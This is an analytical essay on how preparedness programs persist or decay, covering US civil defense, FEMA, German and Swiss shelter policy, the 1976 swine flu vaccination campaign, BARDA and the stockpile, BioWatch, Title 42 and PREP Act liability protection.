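From 1958 the US federal government could pay up to half the cost of a county's civil defense staff, because they were planning for an attack. The county paid the rest and got a director who could also run evacuations during floods. It could use the sirens for tornadoes and the radios and generators in blackouts. Volunteers who had trained for nuclear war practiced their skills on floods and fires. Even county officials who thought war unlikely had a good reason to join the program, since they could show voters results after every flood.

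Federal policy caught up slowly. The Nixon White House recommended a dual-use approach in a memorandum, and in 1981 Congress amended the 1950 Act to allow it explicitly, provided that work on natural disasters did not detract from preparation for attack. This condition was almost impossible to enforce because nobody could measure how much a hurricane exercise had weakened a county's readiness for nuclear war. For the next twelve years, federal officials treated civil defense largely as a source of preparedness grants for state and local governments.

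Congress repealed the 1950 Act in 1994 and moved its main powers into the Stafford Act, the central federal law on disaster relief. Attack then became one of many hazards the law covered. Local officials had changed how they used civil defense money before lawmakers approved the change.

Most historians have judged civil defense by how far it fell short of protecting the country against attack. Roberts (2014), in *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era*, points to its secondary purposes, which included responding to floods, fires and hurricanes. In the keep-or-close test, most historians have considered the expected savings in a war but left out the side benefits, B, which are the only observable results of a program that never faced an attack.

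### Hurricane Andrew and FEMA's secret work

Some of FEMA's equipment was not available for dual use. The agency also worked on continuity of government, which meant keeping the president and other leaders alive and able to give orders after a nuclear attack. This work required advanced communications, and much of it was classified.

When Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in August 1992, FEMA had to buy walkie-talkies from Radio Shack at the last minute, while a state-of-the-art system it had already paid for was unavailable. *Using Organizations*, an article in the journal *Homeland Security Affairs*, blames people "preoccupied with nuclear defense and domestic radicals", who it says had hijacked the agency. President George H. W. Bush sent in federal troops and sidelined FEMA's director.

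Some of the criticism of FEMA was unfair. *FEMA* (1992), a paper from the Disaster Research Center, calls the agency a "convenient target". Local television stations sent inexperienced reporters to look for delays, and commentators compared the response with the previous year's military campaign against Iraq. This coverage led people to expect FEMA itself to rescue people and serve hot meals, although its main job was to coordinate and fund the work of others.

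The point about the radios is harder to dismiss, because FEMA owned the equipment it needed and could not use it. The agency also recovered quickly under James Lee Witt, its director during the Clinton administration, which suggests that its earlier priorities were a large part of the problem. But Witt also improved its management, and nobody can separate the effect of that from the effect of changing its priorities.

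### Mission creep or sensible reuse

*How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War*, in the same journal, makes the opposite complaint, that states had been diverting civil defense money from war preparation to natural disasters since the 1950s. Both criticisms can be right, because they concern different parts of the program. Governors and county officials controlled the grants and spent them on the emergencies they faced. They had no access to the classified equipment, so it stayed reserved for nuclear war even while a hurricane was destroying homes in Florida.

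Reusing the grants fits the definition of mission creep, since money for one purpose spread to another without much debate. It was still sensible, because floods and storms happen every year and a county emergency office would have been worth funding even if nobody had feared the Soviet Union. Congress also had several chances to object, and approved the practice twice.

Converting civil defense to peacetime use preserved only the parts that were useful in peacetime. FEMA had also been responsible for mobilizing industry and manpower for a long war and for dividing scarce resources between the armed forces and civilians. Governors did not need those skills or the shelters to respond to a flood, so few people defended either. A converted program can therefore seem to retain a capacity after losing the part that matters for the original threat.

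According to the research organization CNA (2026), emergency managers shifted their focus with each new disaster, turning to terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to regional planning after hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, and to public health during the 2009 influenza pandemic. FEMA, which had inherited civil defense, became part of the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the agency, and that June he said he wanted to phase it out and leave more of the work to the states. Two months later CNA (2025) argued that the country again faced a foreign threat to its own territory. The new interest in civil defense thus came while FEMA was under pressure to shrink.

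### Germany gives up its shelters

Germany never had many public shelters. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentliche Schutzräume* (2025), a written answer from the federal government to members of parliament, lists 1,967 in 2008, with 1.6 million places, enough for about 2% of the population. All were in the west, because the government had not taken over East Germany's shelters after reunification.

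Most newer shelters protected people against falling debris, fallout, fire, and chemical and biological weapons, and had enough food, water and diesel for a long stay. A few could also withstand a blast of 3 bar, about three times normal air pressure. Some older shelters were bunkers and tunnels from the 1940s, suitable for stays of only three or ten hours.

Official texts give either 2007 (FIM-Portal, 2025) or 2008 (the answer to parliament) as the year Germany gave up the shelters. It did so because civil protection had turned toward natural disasters, climate change and terrorism, and bunkers are of little use against any of these, as Existential Crunch's *The end of the fallout bunker* explains. The federal government stopped the funding and began to release the buildings from their civil defense obligations, which allowed their owners to demolish, gut or convert them.

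Between September 2020 and March 2022, the German government released 260 shelters with about 146,000 places from civil defense use. This cost €405,596, less than €3 per place, and the government also earned money by selling land. It kept no systematic record of the shelters it released before September 2020, and it never checked afterward whether the buildings could become shelters again.

The German government continued to give up shelters until March 17, 2022, three weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. In the first eleven weeks of that year, it gave up 88 shelters with more than 54,000 places. It still has 579, with 477,593 places, but none of them works because nobody has maintained them or replaced their equipment.

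The decision of 2007 or 2008 was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Many European officials assumed that a major war would give years of warning, during which governments could rebuild what they had given up. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was arguably that warning, but Germany continued releasing shelters for another eight years.

### Germany looks for new ones

Rebuilding has been slow. In June 2024 the federal and state interior ministers agreed on the main elements of a new shelter plan, and a working group first met that November. In June 2025 Ralph Tiesler, head of the federal civil protection office, was calling for shelter for a million people (Proto Thema, *Germany one million shelters the country will need in case of war*, 2025). By July 2026 officials had drafted a plan but were still negotiating it with the states.

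Cold War planners expected air raids over wide areas. The German government now expects precise strikes on targets such as power stations and railways, with missiles or drones that arrive within minutes. Few people could reach a large central bunker in that time. Officials therefore want many small refuges in cellars, underground garages and subway stations instead of restoring the old bunkers. The refuges would protect people from flying debris and the pressure wave from an explosion, and a warning app called NINA would show the nearest one.

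This approach has support outside the government. The engineer Norbert Gebbeken argues that Germany does not need a bunker-building drive, since many underground garages are due for renovation anyway and owners could strengthen them cheaply at the same time (Gebbeken 2025, in *Die deutsche Schutzraumstrategie*). This conclusion also suits the government, which has no working bunkers. Such shelters would protect against conventional weapons, but garages without filters or supplies would be poorly suited to sheltering people from nuclear fallout.

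Nobody has published a reliable cost for the plan. In May 2026 the cabinet approved a civil defense program worth about $12 billion, according to Arab News' *Germany to invest in everyday shelters, shifting from Cold War bunkers* (2026). The government's own account, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Umsetzung, Finanzierung und Bundeszuständigkeit des Pakts für den Bevölkerungsschutz* (2026), puts the program at €10 billion up to 2029, all of it already in the budget plans. About €3.3 billion is for the emergency services' digital radio network, and other large sums are for the federal disaster relief agency and its buildings. Shelters will not get most of the money, though the Arab News headline could suggest that they will.

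Opposition members had cited a press report in which Tiesler put the cost of shelters alone at about €10 billion. The government did not address that figure in its reply, but said the federal budget had money to identify suitable buildings. The title of the budget line that funds this work still includes the "winding up of public shelters".

### Switzerland's duty to build or pay

From 1951, Switzerland required municipalities with more than 1,000 inhabitants to have shelters built, according to a parliamentary text in the legal database Omnilex (1992). A constitutional article followed in 1959 and a civil defense law in 1962. By 1992, about 90% of residents had a place in a shelter built to the full standard. In 2022 the country had roughly 370,000 shelters with 9.3 million places for 8.7 million people, or 107% coverage, according to *Konzept Schutzbauten* (2023) from BABS, the federal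 civil protection office. Five cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states, however, have fewer places than residents.

Under Swiss building law, developers pay for most of the shelter system. A developer who builds an apartment house with 38 rooms in an area short of shelter places has to include a shelter for 25 people. If the area already has enough places, the developer instead pays the canton a fee for each place not built. Since January 2026 the fee has been 1,400 Swiss francs (CHF) per place, or CHF 35,000 for this building. The fee equals the average extra cost of building a shelter instead of an ordinary cellar, so developers pay about the same either way. Cantons use the fees to build public shelters and renovate old ones.

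The fee had been between CHF 400 and 800, which no longer covered the cost of a place. According to VBS's *Änderung der Zivilschutzverordnung (Schutzbauten)* (2025), the defense ministry's explanation of the new rules, extensions and conversions that create living space now count as new buildings. Cantons can also require shelters in buildings with fewer than 38 rooms in areas that lack places.

The concrete shells of Swiss shelters last 80 to 100 years, but most ventilators, gas filters and seals last about 40. Most shelters were 30 to 40 years old when the Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS) wrote its plan. Cantons inspect shelters every ten years. If a shelter is 40 or older when inspected, its worn components must be replaced within five years, even if they look intact, because an inspector cannot tell by sight whether a sealed gas filter would still work.

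The 107% figure overstates the protection. The civil protection office has no reliable data on the age and condition of the shelters, and many public shelters lack beds and dry toilets. After the Cold War, Swiss officials also expected several years of warning, so they let owners of shelters built before 1987 wait to buy this equipment until the government required it. Switzerland continued its program, but parts of it decayed much as Germany's had.

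### Why the Swiss duty survived

Swiss politicians tried several times to end the duty to build shelters. The government's message to parliament on civil defense reform, *Botschaft zur Totalrevision der Zivilschutzgesetzgebung* (Bundesrat 2001), lists a 1998 request to abolish it. In 2005 the member of parliament Pierre Kohler called the shelters "relics of other times" that made housing more expensive. The government replied that people could also use them in chemical accidents, natural disasters and nuclear terrorism, according to The Local. In a May 2010 submission, the Social Democrats called for an end to the duty (SP Schweiz 2010).

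Switzerland's requirement to build shelters was most at risk in early 2011, when the debate had turned to abolishing it for homes and building shelters only in hospitals. In March an earthquake and tsunami caused the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan. In June the upper house of the Swiss parliament proposed a compromise, which became law. The compromise exempted owners of smaller buildings and required each new shelter to hold at least 25 people.

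Fukushima was a weak reason to keep a nationwide shelter network designed for war. People near a damaged reactor may need to leave or stay indoors temporarily, but a blast-proof cellar adds little to that. The accident mainly changed how voters felt about radiation. Nevertheless, because of the reprieve, the shelter duty was still in force in 2022, when its original purpose mattered again. Opponents had kept trying to end it. Année Politique Suisse's *Solardächer statt Schutzraumpflicht* records a 2013 proposal to replace it with a duty to install solar panels of similar cost.

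The duty became entrenched in a different way from an agency with a large staff. It has no expiry date and needs no yearly vote on funding. Developers pay once, during construction, when the cost is small compared with the price of the building. Tenants and buyers probably never notice it. Abolishing the duty would save money for people who have not yet built, who are difficult to organize. It would also be unfair to owners who have already paid, an argument that becomes stronger every year.

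The fees also created an interest group, the cantons and municipalities, which held about CHF 880 million in fee revenue at the end of 2022. The money goes to shelters first, but any surplus can pay for civil defense equipment, training and running the fund. The ministry complains that many cantons collected less than the law allowed and spent some of the money on other things, even though they knew renovations were coming. Companies that make shelter components benefit too. Only firms with an office or a contact in Switzerland can get the necessary approval, and the civil protection office says openly that this keeps jobs and expertise in the country.

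Even the critics now accept the goal of a shelter place for every resident, and the dispute is about who should pay. The trade association sgv (2025) explicitly supported the goal but opposed the wider duty on private owners, because it thinks municipalities should make up their own shortages, preferably with larger public shelters. The homeowners' association asked for a lower fee of CHF 465 to 930. A dispute over who pays threatens the program much less than one over whether it should exist.

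### Would the shelters work?

Swiss law requires shelters to protect people against near misses by conventional weapons, and against a nuclear explosion from the distance at which the blast has weakened to about 1 bar. Shelters closer to the explosion could not be relied on to save the people inside.

Farther away, shelters can save many lives because fallout weakens quickly. By a common rule of thumb, radiation falls to a tenth each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold. If the level is 100 after one hour, it is about 10 after seven hours, 1 after two days and 0.1 after two weeks. People who spend those two weeks behind thick concrete avoid most of the dose. This matters for Switzerland, which might suffer more from explosions in neighboring countries than from direct attacks.

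After a large nuclear war, people would come out of the shelters to find no electricity, few hospitals and very little food, and smoke from burning cities could darken the sky and ruin harvests for years. Shelters would then delay many deaths without preventing them. In the keep-or-close test, the share of the loss that the program averts (e) could be large in a limited war and close to zero in an all-out one. Swiss planners can still justify shelters by the smaller wars, but they cannot count the full loss from an all-out war as loss the program would prevent.

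Recent wars have also shown that people may not reach Swiss shelters in time. Swiss rules allow a walk of 30 minutes to a shelter, or an hour in difficult terrain. That was acceptable when planners expected people to move underground well before an attack, but it is far too long when a missile arrives in minutes. Many commuters also spend the day far from their assigned place, and the civil protection office is preparing a separate plan for them. Its view is now close to the German government's, though it regards nearby refuges as an addition to its shelters, not a substitute.

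### A rough price for keeping the option

Swiss prices allow a rough estimate of option value, V. A new shelter place costs CHF 1,400. Upkeep would average CHF 35 per place a year if everything in it wore out after 40 years, or about CHF 18 if nothing needed replacing for 80 years. The real figure should lie between the two, or CHF 160 million to 330 million a year for the whole country. At that rate, the CHF 880 million in the funds would last about three to five years without new fees, so the cantons have good reason to doubt that it will cover the renovations now due.

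Suppose that a country has abandoned its shelters and the danger returns. Assume also that

- rebuilding takes ten years, which is plausible given that Germany spent more than four on a plan and the Swiss ministry warns that late renewal could take decades;
- the chance of an attack is 1% a year while the danger lasts;
- the shelters would save one life for every 500 places, or about 19,000 lives in Switzerland;
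- a life saved is worth CHF 10 million.

A working shelter place is then worth CHF 200 for each year of danger. Ten years without it cost CHF 2,000, and rebuilding it costs CHF 1,400, so the total loss from abandoning it is CHF 3,400. If there is a 2% chance each year that the danger returns, V is CHF 68 per place a year, two to four times the upkeep. Keeping the shelters breaks even at an annual chance of 0.5% to 1%.

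The 2% is a guess. The danger returned once in the three decades after the Cold War, which would suggest about 3% a year, but choosing a case because the threat came back biases the estimate upward.

The number of lives saved matters even more. If shelters saved one life for every 5,000 places, a place would be worth only CHF 20 a year during the danger, about as much as its upkeep. There would be no reason to rebuild it, and so no reason to preserve it in quiet times. V would be close to zero if the next war were either all-out or fought with missiles that left no time to reach shelter.

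The result also depends on warning time. If a government could count on ten years of warning and would start building at once, it would avoid the CHF 2,000 loss, and V would fall to CHF 28, within the range of the upkeep. Officials in both countries made a similar assumption after the Cold War. Germany's experience suggests that a government may fail to act even when the warning comes.

Maintaining Germany's 1.6 million places at the higher Swiss rate would have cost about CHF 56 million a year, or nearly CHF 800 million from 2008 to 2022. That would have been poor value if the government is right that few people could reach a bunker in time. Suppose each place was worth a quarter as much as a Swiss one, or CHF 50 for each year of danger. Ten years of danger would make it worth CHF 500, which would hardly justify rebuilding it. If the danger had a 2% chance of returning each year, V, the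 expected value of keeping the place, would be CHF 10 a year, less than the CHF 35 needed for upkeep.

By this estimate, Germany was right to stop maintaining its bunkers, but it should have kept something cheaper, such as a record of what happened to the buildings it released and a list of the cellars, garages and stations that could serve as refuges. In 2025 the government expected preparing simple refuges in existing buildings to cost little, but in July 2026 it still had to identify them.

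## Pandemic and biological-attack preparedness since 1976

Influenza pandemics, worldwide outbreaks of a new strain of flu, return at irregular intervals. Three occurred in the twentieth century before 1976, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. In 1976, US officials warned that a fourth might be coming and set out to vaccinate the whole country, but the expected pandemic did not occur. After the anthrax letters of 2001 and the spread of bird flu in 2005, the government built lasting institutions to protect against outbreaks and biological attacks. Some of these had deteriorated by the time COVID-19 arrived in 2020, while others proved useful within months.

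### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, the deadliest on record. Tests showed that it had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), by Sencer, who directed the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), and Millar, who ran the vaccination program, attributes the apparent urgency of the vaccine decision to how vaccine was made. Manufacturers grew flu virus in fertilized hens' eggs and had just finished making the next winter's vaccine. If they slaughtered their roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not start again for several months.

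Sencer's memo to the health secretary that March set out four options. The government could leave vaccination to the market, vaccinate everyone, buy vaccine only for groups it already cared for, or run a purely federal program without the states. Sencer recommended vaccinating everyone, because the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". One member of the advisory committee preferred to make the vaccine and stockpile it.

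President Ford announced the program that month, and Congress provided $135 million. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, reconstructs what followed. By midsummer manufacturers had 100 million doses in vats, but insurers refused to cover the companies against lawsuits. Nobody anywhere had caught swine flu for six months, and Congress was in no hurry to help drug companies. Then a mysterious illness struck people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. CDC ruled out swine flu within days, but the scare had already prompted Congress to move ahead with a bill. On August 12 Ford signed a law that required claims over the vaccine to be made against the federal government instead of the manufacturers.

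Vaccination began on October 1. By mid-December more than 40 million civilians had received the shot, twice the number in any earlier flu season. Some small states reached 80% of their adults and others no more than 10%. Investigators found only one new human case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

In late November a Minnesota doctor reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis, after vaccination. CDC showed no interest in a single case. Within a week the state had three more, one of them fatal, and other states were reporting cases. Early data suggested that vaccination had multiplied the risk by eleven, but the risk was still small, at about one case per 105,000 people vaccinated and one death per 2 million. That implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people vaccinated. *Risk of Guillain-Barré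 syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a similar later estimate of about ten extra cases per million.

Ford agreed to suspend the program on December 16. Mass vaccination never resumed, but the following February Califano released some of the vaccine to high-risk people, because those doses also protected against another strain that had broken out in a Miami nursing home.

Judged by deaths alone, the vaccine's side effect was not enough to condemn the program. Suppose a pandemic would have killed one person in 2,500, about the US death rate in the 1957 pandemic, and the vaccine would have halved that risk. Vaccination would then have prevented more deaths than it caused if the chance of a pandemic was above one in 400. Suspending the program was reasonable mainly because the doses could be stored, so officials could resume vaccination if swine flu appeared, having lost only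 time.

### One decision instead of several

Neustadt and Fineberg criticized Sencer for combining decisions that had different deadlines. Manufacturers needed an order within about two weeks, but nobody had to decide in March whether to vaccinate 200 million people in the fall. Sencer's memo presented the two decisions as one, so Ford committed to mass vaccination before he needed to.

Ford's advisers had also given him no way to notice that the case had weakened. In July he asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still "possible" and its probability still "unknown". By then most specialists felt the odds were dropping every week, but describing the probability as "unknown" hid that decline. Ford took the answer as conclusive and went ahead.

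A rough estimate would have helped him. Suppose officials had put the chance of a pandemic at 10% in March and thought that, if one was coming, there was an 80% chance of further outbreaks by July. When none occurred, their estimate would have fallen to about 2%. Preparation could not explain the lack of outbreaks, because nobody outside of trials had yet received the vaccine. There was a good argument for lowering the estimate less, since the 1918 virus had also caused few outbreaks between spring and late summer. If the chance of further outbreaks by July was only 40%, the estimate would have fallen to about 6%. In either case, it would have been reasonable to keep the vaccine, but not urgent to inject everyone on a fixed date.

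Congress's auditors recommended in 1977 that the health department establish points at which it would formally reevaluate such programs. Sencer replied that officials had reconsidered the program in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg, in a chapter called *Reflections*, thought formal reviews would achieve little unless officials had first written down their assumptions, including how many doses each person would need and how well the states would perform. They suggested that experts state in advance what evidence would make the government change course, and to what, which was in effect a question one committee member had put to Sencer. They also proposed an automatic trigger, under which the government would make the vaccine and prepare the states but start injections only after a second outbreak of a given size.

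Sencer and Millar answer that a pandemic would have spread faster than any vaccination drive begun after the second outbreak. The campaign's record supports them. It vaccinated 6.4 million people in one of its best weeks, and at that rate, vaccinating 200 million would have taken about 31 weeks. Skeptical state officials said they could have planned and finished the job within two months of a new outbreak, but this would have required about 23 million shots a week. Fear would have brought more people to the clinics, but the clinics might not have had more nurses to vaccinate them. A trigger was still the better plan, provided the states rehearsed for it, but in 1976 many of them had barely prepared six months after Ford's announcement.

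### The stockpile, BARDA and the PREP Act

The Strategic National Stockpile began in 1999 as a reserve of drugs and vaccines that CDC could send to any city within hours of an attack. It grew quickly after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people. Many of the products it needed did not exist, because no company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a smallpox drug it might never sell. In 2004 Congress therefore set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy such products once companies had developed them.

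Even with a promised purchase, a company could run out of money during the years of trials between a laboratory result and a finished product. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to pay for development during those years. BARDA shares the cost of late trials and factories, and it can end a contract when a product fails.

Congress had dealt with liability in December 2005, in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act. Under the act, the health secretary can issue a declaration naming a threat and the products used against it. People harmed by those products then cannot sue the companies that make them, the officials who plan their use or the staff who administer them, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. They can instead apply to a federal compensation fund, usually within a year. The act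 gave manufacturers more certainty than they had in 1976, but it offered injured people much less. In 1976 the injured had kept the right to sue the government, which eventually paid them roughly $90 million.

BARDA's work in 2020 showed the value of maintaining a program before it is needed, which defenders of such programs often claim but can rarely demonstrate. BARDA already had staff who knew how to contract for vaccines, while a new agency would have needed months just to hire people. By mid-April, it had committed more than $900 million to COVID-19 vaccines from Johnson & Johnson and Moderna, a month before the White House announced its larger vaccine program.

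### Money after each scare

Congress paid for preparedness mostly in bursts:

| Years | Threat | Emergency funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | Bird flu | $6.1 billion |
| 2009 | H1N1 flu pandemic | $7.7 billion |
| 2014 | Ebola | $5.4 billion |
| 2016 | Zika | $1.1 billion |

Regular budgets shrank between scares. The main federal grant for state and local health departments fell from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, a drop of about half after inflation. A similar grant for hospitals fell from $515 million to about $275 million. Emergency money also came late. President Obama asked for Zika funds in February 2016, and Congress didn't approve them until September. In the meantime the administration moved almost $600 million from other accounts, most of it left over from Ebola. Health departments can buy supplies with emergency money, but they can't easily hire an epidemiologist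 on a grant that may be gone in two years. One would expect this pattern if voters reward relief more than preparation.

During the 2009 pandemic the stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that hospital staff wear, and it never replaced most of them. Its yearly budget dropped from $596 million in 2010 to $478 million in 2013, and for much of the decade nearly half of the money went to anthrax vaccine from a single company, Emergent BioSolutions. The vaccine had almost no other buyer, so production would probably have ended without the stockpile. Masks had a large commercial market, and the stockpile's managers assumed they could buy more when they needed them. But in early 2020 demand for masks surged worldwide. The stockpile held about 12 million N95s, while health officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion in a year.

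Replacing the 85 million masks at about a dollar each would have cost only a sixth of one year's budget. At the estimated rate of use, they would have lasted nine days, compared with little more than one day for the 12 million. Replacing them would have protected many nurses in the first weeks, when masks were hardest to find. After that, only factories that could expand quickly would have met the need.

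### The White House office closed in 2018

Presidents have repeatedly opened and closed White House posts for health emergencies. Bill Clinton appointed a health security adviser to the National Security Council staff in 1998. George W. Bush dropped the post in 2001 and restored it after the anthrax letters. Barack Obama merged it into other offices in 2009, then created a directorate for global health security and biodefense after the Ebola epidemic. In May 2018 Donald Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, closed that directorate as part of a reorganization. Its head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left the same week, and some of the staff moved to a new directorate that combined biodefense with the control of weapons of mass destruction.

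In March 2020 two former officials argued publicly about whether the reorganization had mattered. Beth Cameron, who had run the directorate under Obama, said its job had been to notice an outbreak early and get all the agencies moving before it became a crisis, and that the government was slow without it. Tim Morrison, who had run the combined directorate, denied that anyone had dissolved the office. He said the NSC staff had grown too large, the same experts were still working on the subject, and combining related fields had made the work stronger.

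The warnings of January 2020 partly support Morrison. Early that month, the combined directorate received intelligence that the virus would probably reach the United States, and within weeks its staff were discussing measures such as keeping people home from work. The president did not declare a national emergency until March 13. A separate office could hardly have warned much earlier, and it might have met the same resistance.

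Cameron's argument is stronger on coordination. CDC's first test kits were faulty, and laboratories lost most of February waiting for replacements. A senior official with no other duties might have pushed sooner for hospitals and companies to develop their own tests. That would have helped, though nobody can say how likely it was. The closure probably made the response somewhat worse, but it cannot account for most of the delay.

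### How BioWatch works

President Bush announced BioWatch, a network that samples city air for biological weapons, in his 2003 State of the Union address. The new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had the first collectors running within 80 days by adapting equipment already used for other air monitoring. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) describes a network of about 600 collectors in more than 30 places, with a budget of $87 million a year.

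Each collector draws air through a filter, usually for 24 hours. A technician takes the filter to a public health laboratory, which uses the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. The laboratory first runs one test for each of five agents, including anthrax. If any test is positive, the laboratory runs several more for other genetic signatures of the same agent. If those are positive too, it declares an alarm, and a committee of local officials decides what to do. The alarm comes 12 to 36 hours after the agent reaches the filter.

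From 2003 through 2014, BioWatch laboratories declared 149 alarms, none of which came from an attack or a threat to public health. Most came from harmless, naturally occurring relatives of the bacterium that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever. Before BioWatch, scientists had had no reason to look for them in city air. Local officials disregarded the alerts, sometimes after hours of tense debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). DHS had argued that these were not "false positives", because the system had detected something real. The detections were accurate in that sense, but they did not help a mayor decide whether to hand out antibiotics.

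DHS tightened the tests in 2011 and 2012, and there were no alarms from then through the end of 2014. GAO thought this was consistent with a real improvement but noted that the yearly number of alarms had varied widely before, for unexplained reasons.

### Why nearly every alarm is false

BioWatch's tests rarely produced false alarms. With 600 collectors sampled daily, laboratories examine about 219,000 filters a year. There were 149 false alarms in 12 years, or about 12.4 a year, which is roughly one for every 18,000 filters. But real attacks are so rare that even this error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

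Suppose that terrorists release an agent in a monitored city once in 100 years, and that BioWatch detects 80% of such attacks. It would then give 0.008 true alarms a year, and the chance that any one alarm was real would be

0.008 / (0.008 + 12.4) ≈ 0.06%, or about one in 1,550.

Even if attacks came once in ten years, the chance that an alarm was real would be below one in 150. If the improved tests gave one false alarm every two years and attacks came once a century, the chance would be about one in 64.

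Officials can learn more from how many collectors react than from the alarm itself, because a large cloud of anthrax should reach several of them. If 90% of real attacks but only 1% of false alarms would set off a group of neighboring collectors, an alarm from such a group would raise the odds of a real attack about 90-fold. At the old error rate, the chance that the alarm was real would rise from one in 1,550 to about one in 18. Officials were therefore right to do nothing drastic about single alarms. But BioWatch's only purpose is to save time, and the danger is that after years of false alarms officials will take just as long to act on a real one.

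### The canceled upgrade and the missing evidence

DHS began work in 2003 on a "laboratory in a box" that would test the air every four to six hours and report the results automatically. Faster results would have been useful in subways and airports, but a machine that ran six tests a day at the old error rate would have given about 74 false alarms a year. After testing difficulties, DHS asked for a comparison with the alternatives, concluded that the upgrade's advantages did not justify its cost, and canceled it in April 2014.

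The following year GAO found that DHS did not know how well the existing system worked. Officials said it could detect a catastrophic attack, defined as one causing 10,000 casualties, but they had never worked out how sensitive the equipment must be to do that. DHS could not test the system by releasing live anthrax in a city, so it relied on substitute organisms, sealed chambers and computer models. It had not combined the results into an estimate for the whole network. GAO advised against any further upgrade until DHS had made that estimate, and the department generally agreed.

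The case for BioWatch depends on figures that nobody has. If an early warning would save 2,000 lives, valued at $10 million each, and the network detects 80% of attacks, the program would break even on its budget of $87 million a year with one attack about every 180 years. If officials acted so slowly that they saved only 200 lives, it would need an attack about every 18 years to break even. After more than two decades of operation, the government still doesn't know whether BioWatch is good value or nearly worthless.

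DHS tried again to replace BioWatch. Defense Daily's *DHS Counter WMD Chief Plans To Replace BioWatch With Nationwide Sensor Network* describes a plan for a wide array of faster sensors by James McDonnell, who ran the department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction. The department later paused that effort too, pending an assessment of what the technology could do, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*. BioWatch kept running after each failed replacement because closing it would have left nothing in its place.

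The network has had the side benefit of bringing local officials together. An opinion article in The Hill argues that BioWatch committees in Seattle were the only setting where public health and public safety leaders met regularly, and credits that group with the first detection of COVID-19 in the country. The meetings were probably valuable, but a city can hold monthly meetings for very little money, so they are a weak reason to keep 600 air samplers.

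By 2026 BioWatch had outlasted the office that ran it. In 2023 the Biden administration was lobbying to save that office, which had a budget of about $400 million and a legal mandate due to expire in December, according to Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (2023). The office survived that deadline, but the spending law of April 2026 broke it up. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*, FEMA received an $84 million "Biological Support Program". That amount is close to what BioWatch cost in 2015. DHS was still offering about 20 grants that spring, worth $10 million in all, under the name *Homeland Security BioWatch Program*. The president's 2027 budget proposal would keep funding BioWatch but move the work again, to the department's cybersecurity agency, AFCEA reports.

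Congress did not rewrite the statute that created the office. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, notes that the law still provides for an assistant secretary, although a coordinator with less influence now oversees the work. Coyle thinks some of the transfers make sense, such as giving radiation scanners to the border agency that uses them. The office's tasks continued after it closed, as they did with the agencies Lewis counted.

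### Title 42 at the border

A 1944 law, in Title 42 of the US Code, lets health officials bar people from entering the country if they might bring in a dangerous disease. On March 20, 2020, CDC used it to order the expulsion of migrants who arrived at the land borders without valid documents. Border officers could send them back within hours, usually without a chance to ask for asylum. By the time the order ended on May 11, 2023, officers had carried out more than 2.8 million expulsions. Some people were expelled more than once, because expulsion carried no legal penalty and many tried again. The share of migrants caught more than once in a year rose from 7% in 2019 to 27% in 2021.

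The government argued that border stations were too crowded to keep people apart, and that an outbreak there could infect migrants and officers and then fill small local hospitals. This was a serious argument in March 2020, when there was no vaccine and hardly any testing. The Biden administration also accepted it and kept the order through the waves of new variants in 2021, but exempted children traveling alone.

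Experts at the CDC doubted the order from the start. Anne Schuchat, then the agency's second-ranking official, later told congressional investigators that most of the evidence at the time did not support it. Truck drivers and US citizens continued to cross the border, and they could carry the virus as easily as anyone else.

The health argument for the order was weakest at the end. In April 2022 CDC announced that the order was no longer necessary and would end in May. A group of states sued, mainly because they expected more migrants and higher costs, and a federal judge kept the order in place. When the Supreme Court extended it again that December, Justice Neil Gorsuch objected in dissent that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis." Gorsuch was right, because the power had gained supporters who valued it for reasons unrelated to disease, and they kept it in use for almost a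 year after CDC wanted to stop.

### Liability protection until 2029

The COVID-19 declaration under the PREP Act has lasted even longer. The health secretary issued it in March 2020, to run until October 2024. The public health emergency ended in May 2023, but in December 2024 the department extended it to the end of 2029. The declaration also covers seasonal flu shots that pharmacists give, which have little to do with the COVID-19 emergency.

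The department argued that COVID-19 still posed a credible risk and that the declaration gave pharmacists in every state the authority to vaccinate. Manufacturers could also cite 1976, when a lack of insurance stopped a vaccine program for weeks. But by 2024 companies were selling COVID-19 vaccines through ordinary commercial channels, and Congress had had years to move them into the more generous compensation program for routine vaccines. That would have been a better solution, but it required an act of Congress, while the health secretary could extend the declaration with a signature. The delay has hurt people injured by the vaccines. They had filed more than 13,000 COVID-19 claims with the emergency fund by 2025, and it had paid only a few dozen.

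### Preparedness after COVID-19

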